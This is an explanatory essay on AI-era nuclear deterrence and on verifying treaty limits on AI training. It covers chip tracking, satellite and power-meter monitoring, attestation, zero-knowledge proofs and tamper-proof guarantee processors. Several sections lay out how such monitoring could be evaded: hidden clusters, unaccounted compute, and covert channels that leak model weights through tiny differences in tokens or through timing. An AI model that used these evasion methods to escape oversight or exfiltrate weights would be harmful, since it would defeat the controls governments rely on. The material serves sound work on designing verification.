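Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that no computer, however powerful, can be counted on to lift the fog of war. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains two of the book's reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, and an enemy may have planted some of it. Analysts need a theory to decide which reports to ignore, and they can't get that theory from the reports themselves. The second is that the data are hard to combine, because many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings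 rule some of these out, but the computing power needed to combine them can grow faster than anyone can provide it, so the answer may come too late to use in a war.

Lin adds that this mathematical limit applies to the worst cases, and that real battlefields may be easier. A computer might also produce a nearly correct picture with much less work. That would often be good enough for a commander in a conventional war, but it could leave out a submarine. The defender can also try to create the worst case. It knows its own forces and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess them. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender, partly because it can improve deception. His argument is weaker for a country with few launchers and few roads to hide them on.

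### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect nuclear deterrence to survive. Many countermeasures are cheap and simple, such as hanging nets over roads or driving launchers faster, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them. Their main worry is that if one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt, those rivals may be vulnerable for a while. The Soviet Union was vulnerable in this way while the United States was tracking its submarines, though never enough for a disarming strike.

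Rivals can see some of these changes coming, such as when a country builds a missile defense system or places sensors across an ocean. But Winter-Levy points out that they might see nothing if a country got much better at analyzing data it already had. They would then have no reason to take countermeasures, and they could never be sure that such a breakthrough had not already happened.

A government with this ability might still decide not to use it. For several years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Killing the enemy's leaders also might not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed.

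How good tracking has to be to make a first strike attractive depends partly on how much damage leaders would accept. Most academic strategists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the rest would hardly matter. US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that weapons able to limit the damage are worth having. A leader who takes that view might see an advantage in striking first long before AI could find every weapon.

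### Acting on a false belief

An example supports Mueller's warning that fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if the strike is impossible. Suppose A and B each hold half of a stake worth 1, and A would lose 10 in a nuclear attack by B. If A attacks and destroys all of B's weapons, it gets the whole stake. If it misses any, B retaliates. Let *q* be the chance that A's attack succeeds and *r* the chance that B will attack if A waits. Attacking is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) to A, and waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*.

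If A is certain that B will not attack, attacking is better than waiting only when A's chance of success is above 95 percent. If A thinks there is an even chance that B is about to attack, 48 percent is enough. A would make the same choice even if B had no plan to attack and no way to track A's forces. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and sees more danger in this kind of mutual fear during a crisis.

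A could also overestimate its chance of success. Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and that governments could take more chances in a crisis because they thought AI had given them better surveillance. He also expects countries that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike to take more risks with AI, for example by relying on it to detect an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned, but a more trusting officer might have passed the warning on.

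Chyba thinks even a flawed tracking system would probably be destabilizing, because the countries it covered would plan for the worst. They might do so even if the satellites openly served some other purpose. They might prepare to launch as soon as they detected an attack, or jam the satellites during a crisis, and the jamming could look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy adds that a country worried about its communications might let junior commanders launch weapons, which makes an accident more likely.

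### What rivals can safely reveal

Openness makes striking first more attractive when it shows where a rival's weapons are now, how they move, or which ones are decoys. It has the opposite effect when it shows how many weapons the rival has, how fast the rival is building more, or that the rival is not preparing to attack. A monitoring system could in principle report totals and withhold locations, but each country would have to trust that its rival never saw the original data.

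Rivals could also limit the sensors. Chyba suggests keeping satellite networks too small to follow mobile missiles, and notes that the number of satellites and their orbits are easy to verify. He sees no workable way to inspect the AI that analyzes the images, so a treaty would have to limit what the satellites can collect. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, because only its rivals would benefit. But in the example above, fear of attack makes a rival far more willing to strike first, so the leader would also be safer if it could show that it could not track the rival's weapons.

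## Checking limits on AI development

AI software is hard to inspect because outsiders can't photograph it and its owner can copy or change it in seconds. But the most capable AI systems depend on large numbers of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Most plans for verifying limits on AI therefore start with the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country has described its declared AI work truthfully, and that it is not doing other large-scale AI work in secret. For example, if an agreement requires developers to test whether a new model would help people build weapons of mass destruction, inspectors need to know that the developer tested the same model it released and has no untested model running elsewhere.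 Good verification cannot make up for a badly chosen rule, since a model might pass the required test and still be dangerous.

### Why computing power is the usual target

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can block sales of the chips, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. Only a few companies supply the chips and what is needed to make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

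Some laws already set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. But Ansari notes that regulators rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent way to check them. Self-reporting may be acceptable when a government regulates its own companies, but not in an agreement between rivals.

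*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would cover models already being trained in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

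Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in four years, barely enough to require approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

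Developers can also improve a system's answers by using more computation when they run it, and a limit on training does not cover this. If a dangerous system already exists, a ban on training new ones will not stop anyone from using it.

Distributed training also makes limits harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run. Developers now prefer a few big sites, but a ban would give a cheater reason to use many small ones, so inspectors may need to monitor sites too small to break the limit alone.

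### Counting the chips

A verification regime would begin with an inventory of chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Analysts often measure capacity in "H100-equivalents" because chips differ in speed. Within 120 days, each country would have to move such clusters into declared facilities and list their locations, chip types and serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had made sure they were destroyed.

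Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that would report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal, and the time it took to reply would show the maximum distance it could be from each server. Inspectors would then need to make far fewer visits, but the method depends on protecting a secret key inside each chip from the government that controls the chip.

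Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center, and the draft treaty would halt production at any factory they could not monitor. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Tracking will become harder if more countries make advanced chips. China already makes some, though a shortage of high-speed memory limits production. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Inspectors would then need good access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

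### Finding undeclared sites

An inventory of AI chips misses any that aren't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

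Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents may have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 can fit in a 12-meter container.

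Electricity records are likewise more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they base this figure on a single analysis. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

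Whether 10,000 is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do in a similar calculation, that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

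| H100-equivalents | Detectable if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Much less often | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Probably not | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the higher ceiling, but not the lower one. However, the higher ceiling allows more powerful systems, and it would protect less each year as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would have to drop to 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years to prevent the same abilities.

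The treaty's drafters accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would rely on each government to search its own territory using sales records, mandatory reports and the police, with foreign inspectors watching. This should work well against a company that defies its government, but it is much weaker against a government running the secret project itself.

### Watching Horinger from space

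Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn without an agreement. Researchers at Epoch AI have followed it since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) explains how they used satellite pictures to judge when each building opened. Only two of the three construction zones had enough cooling for AI chips. In June 2025, colored smears on the pictures showed that fans on the first building were turning. The following March, there was water vapor above its cooling towers, while a crane still stood over the next building. By May, that building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside.

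Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips Huawei had available that the Horinger data center grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. By then it had 170 megawatts of power for its computers and had cost about $6.4 billion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that it had 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

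An estimate like this could calm an American government that feared China was about to overtake it, though an estimate for one site is weak evidence of a country's total computing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's wider database covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Horinger was an easy case because nobody hid it. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government has announced progress since. Satellite pictures also cannot always show who is using a site. Another, larger site in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one of several methods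 for monitoring future AI agreements.

The 10,000-chip figure will change because it depends on how efficient the chips are. Horinger's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so 10 megawatts there supports only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Satellites that can find any 10-megawatt site would find clusters of such chips that small. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to notice will be able to do more computing.

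### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which a data center records all its work, inspectors check the records, and the owner shows that too little computing time is left over for a banned training run.

If the limit is low, inspectors can leave very little computing unaccounted for. Suppose they can account for 95 percent of what 10,000 H100s could have done in a month. The other 5 percent is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations under the assumptions in the table. That would break the limit in the draft treaty. At the same monthly rate, the unaccounted computing would take more than 60 years to reach a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>.

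Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Such computers do not yet exist, and Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order". Inspectors could also use software to identify training from electricity use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

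Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data to answer users' questions in text, but not enough for many groups to train a large model together efficiently. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

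Inspectors can put electricity meters outside the computers, so they don't have to trust the owner's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so a machine that used more than its declared work needed must have done something else. But the energy an operation uses varies, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a reading leaves possible. They express it as a share, β, of the most the machine could have done with the type of arithmetic its owner declared. If the declared work uses a share *h* of that capacity, then hidden work can be no more than

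β(*h*) = the smaller of *sh* + *b* and γ(1 − *h*).

The first expression is the limit set by energy. The term *s* reflects uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, and *b* reflects uncertainty about how much the machine uses when idle. Both are larger if hidden work uses little energy. The second expression is the limit set by time, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor γ accounts for faster types of arithmetic.

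Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip put *s* at about 2.14 and *b* at about 0.26, and γ is 2. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity, where both expressions equal about 1.16. A meter then cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. In an experiment on a real chip, the three researchers showed that a reading consistent with honest work could leave room for hidden work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity.

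Further information lowers the bound:

- It falls to 0.34 if inspectors repeat the declared work on their own computers. They would also have to know how fast the chip's clock was running, which no deployable method can yet tell them. Without that, the bound stays at about 1.
- It falls to 0.071 if inspectors can also assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads that the researchers measured.
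- It falls to 0.059 if they can also rule out the very low background power of a chip that has not been in use.

Even 0.059 is more than the 5 percent gap in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because the measurements come from one chip model and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole data center. They see power readings as one source of evidence to combine with others, such as an antenna beside the machines that might detect the clock speed.

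### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence so that an agreement does not depend on any one of them. They consider the layers largely independent and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a trustworthy record of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but strong ones need research and perhaps new chips |
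| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research, but could work with existing chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
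| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies and lies | Ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spying, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The first three layers need much more work before they could withstand a determined government. The study of power readings, which Baker also worked on, suggests that the third layer will be weak if it relies on electricity meters alone. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for treaties were the least developed. Counters inside chips that securely record every operation might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated.

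Scher and Thiergart reply that human inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to be present at the data center and give written approval before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. They would review the code and data but could not take copies away. But an agreement that relied on inspectors would probably face the most severe form of the transparency-security trade-off.

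Under the draft, surprise inspections would need approval from a council that acts by consensus and would at first consist of only the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a search of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, but no member has ever asked for one.

Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering them money, anonymity and asylum for their families. A US program for reporting financial crime pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A large secret data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowing also becomes less effective as the number of chips falls, because a smaller data center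 needs fewer people.

Even perfect monitoring may leave little time to respond. The draft treaty lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can go on using today's AI. A country that openly abandoned the treaty could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A site the size of Horinger could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three and a half hours and 10<sup>27</sup> in about five months. The drafters acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they judge that too great a sacrifice.

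### Limits on research

A cap on training compute will not limit AI capabilities for long if researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify, such as work on distributed training. Its drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

Checking such a ban is harder than counting chips, because much of the research needs very few of them. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project would need more chips to be sure its methods work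 at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

Researchers may be easier to track than experiments. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Inspectors could interview them, and making the research a crime would discourage most of them and their funders. He guesses informally that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

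He lists 28 methods for enforcing a research ban. At known AI companies, he favors software that reviews code and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. The software would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that it had checked everything. Another method is to search the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar techniques. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but would then want a large data center to use it. This check could keep the algorithm out of the biggest data centers, but not hidden ones.

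Many of these methods would also give a government new powers over its own people. Scher warns that officials could use them to suppress legitimate research or political opposition, and considers whistleblower programs among the least open to abuse.

He regards secret data centers as the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, who may refuse to join or inform on it. With capable enough AI, it would need only the chips, and running AI systems takes far fewer chips than training them. An agreement could try to stop such systems from being built or spreading. But no test can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and Scher doubts that AI companies could stop a well-resourced government from stealing a model.

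## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A treaty inspector may need only one answer, such as whether a data center has trained a model above the agreed limit. Anything else the inspector learns is a risk to the inspected country. The main technical hope for easing this trade-off between transparency and security is to give the inspector the answer and nothing more. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would improve detection without making the monitored side easier to attack.

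### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ben is color-blind, and Anna wants to convince him that the colors differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds up one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and holds them up again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is almost certain that the colors differ. He still doesn't know which ball is red, because Anna told him only whether he had swapped them, which he already knew.

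Cryptographers have extended the idea to computer programs. A prover can show that a program gave a certain result on secret data. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some kinds of proof take much less time to check than the program takes to run.

The proof does not protect secrets that the statement itself gives away. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a public specification may be so detailed that only one system could fit it. A series of answers can also reveal a secret. Suppose an inspector can name any amount of computation, and a laboratory has to prove whether its latest training run used more. By halving the possible range each time, the inspector could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range with ten questions. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

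The statement being proved also has to be precise. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, and that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm. A proof might establish that a training run stayed below 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but not that the resulting model is safe.

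### Missiles and warheads

Arms inspectors used a cruder form of this separation in the 1980s. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz write that the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. The inspectors saw the readings, so this was not a zero-knowledge proof, but the readings were too coarse to reveal much about a warhead's design.

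A treaty that limited warheads would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object offered for dismantling was a real warhead, and a picture sharp enough to prove it would also show how to build one. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution in the journal *Nature*. The inspector first picks a warhead from a deployed missile to serve as a template, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Neutrons then pass through the template and the offered object and strike detectors behind each.

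Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the image expected from a genuine warhead. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot and 450 at another. The owner preloads 700 at the first spot and 550 at the second, so both total 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 350 neutrons through at the first spot would bring the total there to 1,050.

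The owner could try to match the preloaded image to the fake, so the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object. A set made to suit the fake has a 50 percent chance of ending up behind the template, where it would expose the fraud. Each repetition of the test makes cheating riskier, as in the game with the balls.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates a similar test with slower neutrons. It stresses that the encryption is physical and happens before any measurement. The inspector never receives a file that a better computer might later decode. But both sides must still agree that the template is a real warhead. According to *ZKPs* (2020), researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have developed an experimental version. No treaty has used one, and *Warhead Verification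 with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still calls verifying warheads without revealing their design a long-standing challenge.

### Attestation and repeated work

Unlike a warhead, which stays the same from day to day, a data center can run a permitted program in the morning and a banned one in the afternoon. In principle, its owner could give a zero-knowledge proof of every training run. But producing such a proof for a large model would take far more computing than the training itself, and the proof would show only that the declared training took place, not that the chips did no other work. Most proposals therefore rely on methods that need less computing.

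One method is attestation. A chip with secure hardware contains a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs the hash with the key. The signature shows that a chip with that key loaded that exact program, without revealing the program to the inspector. A chip could also sign a count of the operations it had performed.

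The inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the casing that keeps the owner away from the key. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheater, because Nvidia built them to find faults and the chip's internal software can access them. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a series of attestations may unintentionally reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

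Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the declared work. The owner sends them hashes of its records as the work proceeds but keeps the records themselves. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching records to a closed facility, which repeats the work and reports only whether the results agree. The owner cannot rewrite a record after sending its hash, because the new version would not match the hash.

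Checking a fairly small random sample of records can be enough to expose falsification. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the same checks have a 0.3 percent chance. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a large training run disguised as ordinary work but likely to miss a brief violation.

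The owner's data is readable inside the closed facility, so the owner must trust that only the verdict gets out, and the inspectors must trust that the facility did the work. Repeating the work also may not give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheater can hide information in them.

### Recording traffic without a shared processor

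Each of these methods needs at least one processor that both sides trust, and rivals may never agree on one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification by Ilhan and colleagues, which concludes that no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. The design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 tries to avoid this problem.

One proposal places a gateway on every cable that connects a data center's computers to the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, sits on the cable to the inspectors and gives the owner an identical copy of whatever they receive. The owner can therefore check that no secrets are getting out without trusting the inspectors' processor.

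The owner might also try to smuggle information past the inspectors by hiding it in fields of internet traffic whose values hardly matter, such as port numbers. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Neither side could trust numbers chosen by the other, so each commits to a number before both are revealed and combined. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot control the result. The gateway also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, so that the owner cannot send a message through the timing.

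Some hidden channels remain:

- The owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or piece of a word, that an AI model writes, by exploiting the small differences that inspectors have to tolerate. A cluster of 200,000 chips writing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.
- The owner could fake hardware failures and choose the moment at which an answer breaks off. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

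The first figure is a worst case, and it would fall toward zero if AI systems gave exactly repeatable results. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes its V4 model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. They do not expect anyone to stop the smallest leaks, because the side hiding the message has the advantage when data leaks very slowly. A thousand bits is far too little to carry a model but might be enough to describe a flaw in a rival's software.

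The gateway makes the results of secret work hard to take out of the data center, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. This helps less if the owner is willing to abandon the agreement and use a secretly trained model openly. The design assumes that inspectors can rule out every other connection, including radio signals and messages sent through power lines. Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

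### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious plan, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would put a second processor next to every AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that detects tampering. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor". It could report how many operations the chip had performed, or whether the chip had followed a set of rules, without revealing the underlying data. It could also block forbidden work, which raises separate questions about who would set the rules.

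Governments would hesitate to trust a guarantee processor designed by a rival, partly because of suspected backdoors in earlier security standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest, in *Part III* of a series on the technology, that two rival blocs could each build one to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too, and countries outside the blocs could trust the device if they did not expect the two blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. The blocs would still need a trustworthy enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc.

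They would also oversee the factories and thoroughly test one finished device in a thousand. This test would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1 percent chance if there were ten. A secret training run would need many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one. Random testing is therefore better at enforcing a limit on training than at protecting the secrets that pass through the devices.

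Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than many small circuits spread across a chip, but that one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

### Filterability

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposes a general test for such systems, which he calls filterability. Under Vaynman's demonstrable control, the monitoring side must prove that it limits what it collects. To pass Daley's test, a system must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and must let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would fail this test.

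He wants engineers to measure what leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other evidence, such as satellite images and job advertisements. Inspectors can also keep the answers and analyze them years later with better AI, so a careful government will judge the risk by what future systems might find.

Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about leaks allows less access, its rival becomes less certain of compliance, and the rival then demands more access. Filterability could slow this cycle. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think it shows that filtering would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Filtering also cannot limit what a country's spies learn by other means.

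### If one side can break the codes

All of these methods except the physical test for warheads depend on cryptography. A country that could forge signatures could send false attestations. If it could find two records with the same hash, it could show inspectors the harmless one. An inspector who could break encryption could read what the system was supposed to hide.

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger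 versions remain impractical to attack, and the discovery affected no system in use.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI had found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the mathematical structures on which several new encryption standards rest. On large enough problems, the algorithm would be much faster than experts had thought possible. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that the current US standards are safe from this attack for now, because even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The attack is still a danger because the amount of computation it needs grows slowly as the problem gets larger, and the panel expects others to improve it soon. Other results in the same release strengthened the case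 for a less efficient kind of lattice cryptography.

Anthropic published what it found, so everyone can respond. A discovery that became known two days later is more troubling for verification. US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

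A Chinese official negotiating over a verification system that December would have known that the American government knew of a flaw in some common form of cryptography, but not whether the proposed system used that form. The United States could not have settled the question with a promise, because nobody can prove that they do not know a secret. Revealing the flaw would have been convincing, but the United States would have lost its advantage, as it would by revealing other clandestine capabilities.

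Suspicion alone can therefore prevent an agreement. Suppose a country gains 1 from a deal if its secrets stay safe and loses 4 if the inspectors can read them. It should refuse the deal if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its secrets can be read, even if the inspectors actually cannot read them.

Designers can choose whether the owner or the inspectors bear more of the risk that someone breaks a commitment. If only one record fits the commitment, someone with unlimited computing power could work out what it is. If several fit, the commitment alone can never reveal the record, but an owner with enough computing power could find a different one to show the inspectors. The second kind seems better suited to a treaty between rivals, because the owner would have to break it before the inspectors asked for the record, whereas inspectors could store a commitment of the first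 kind and wait decades for the means to read it. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

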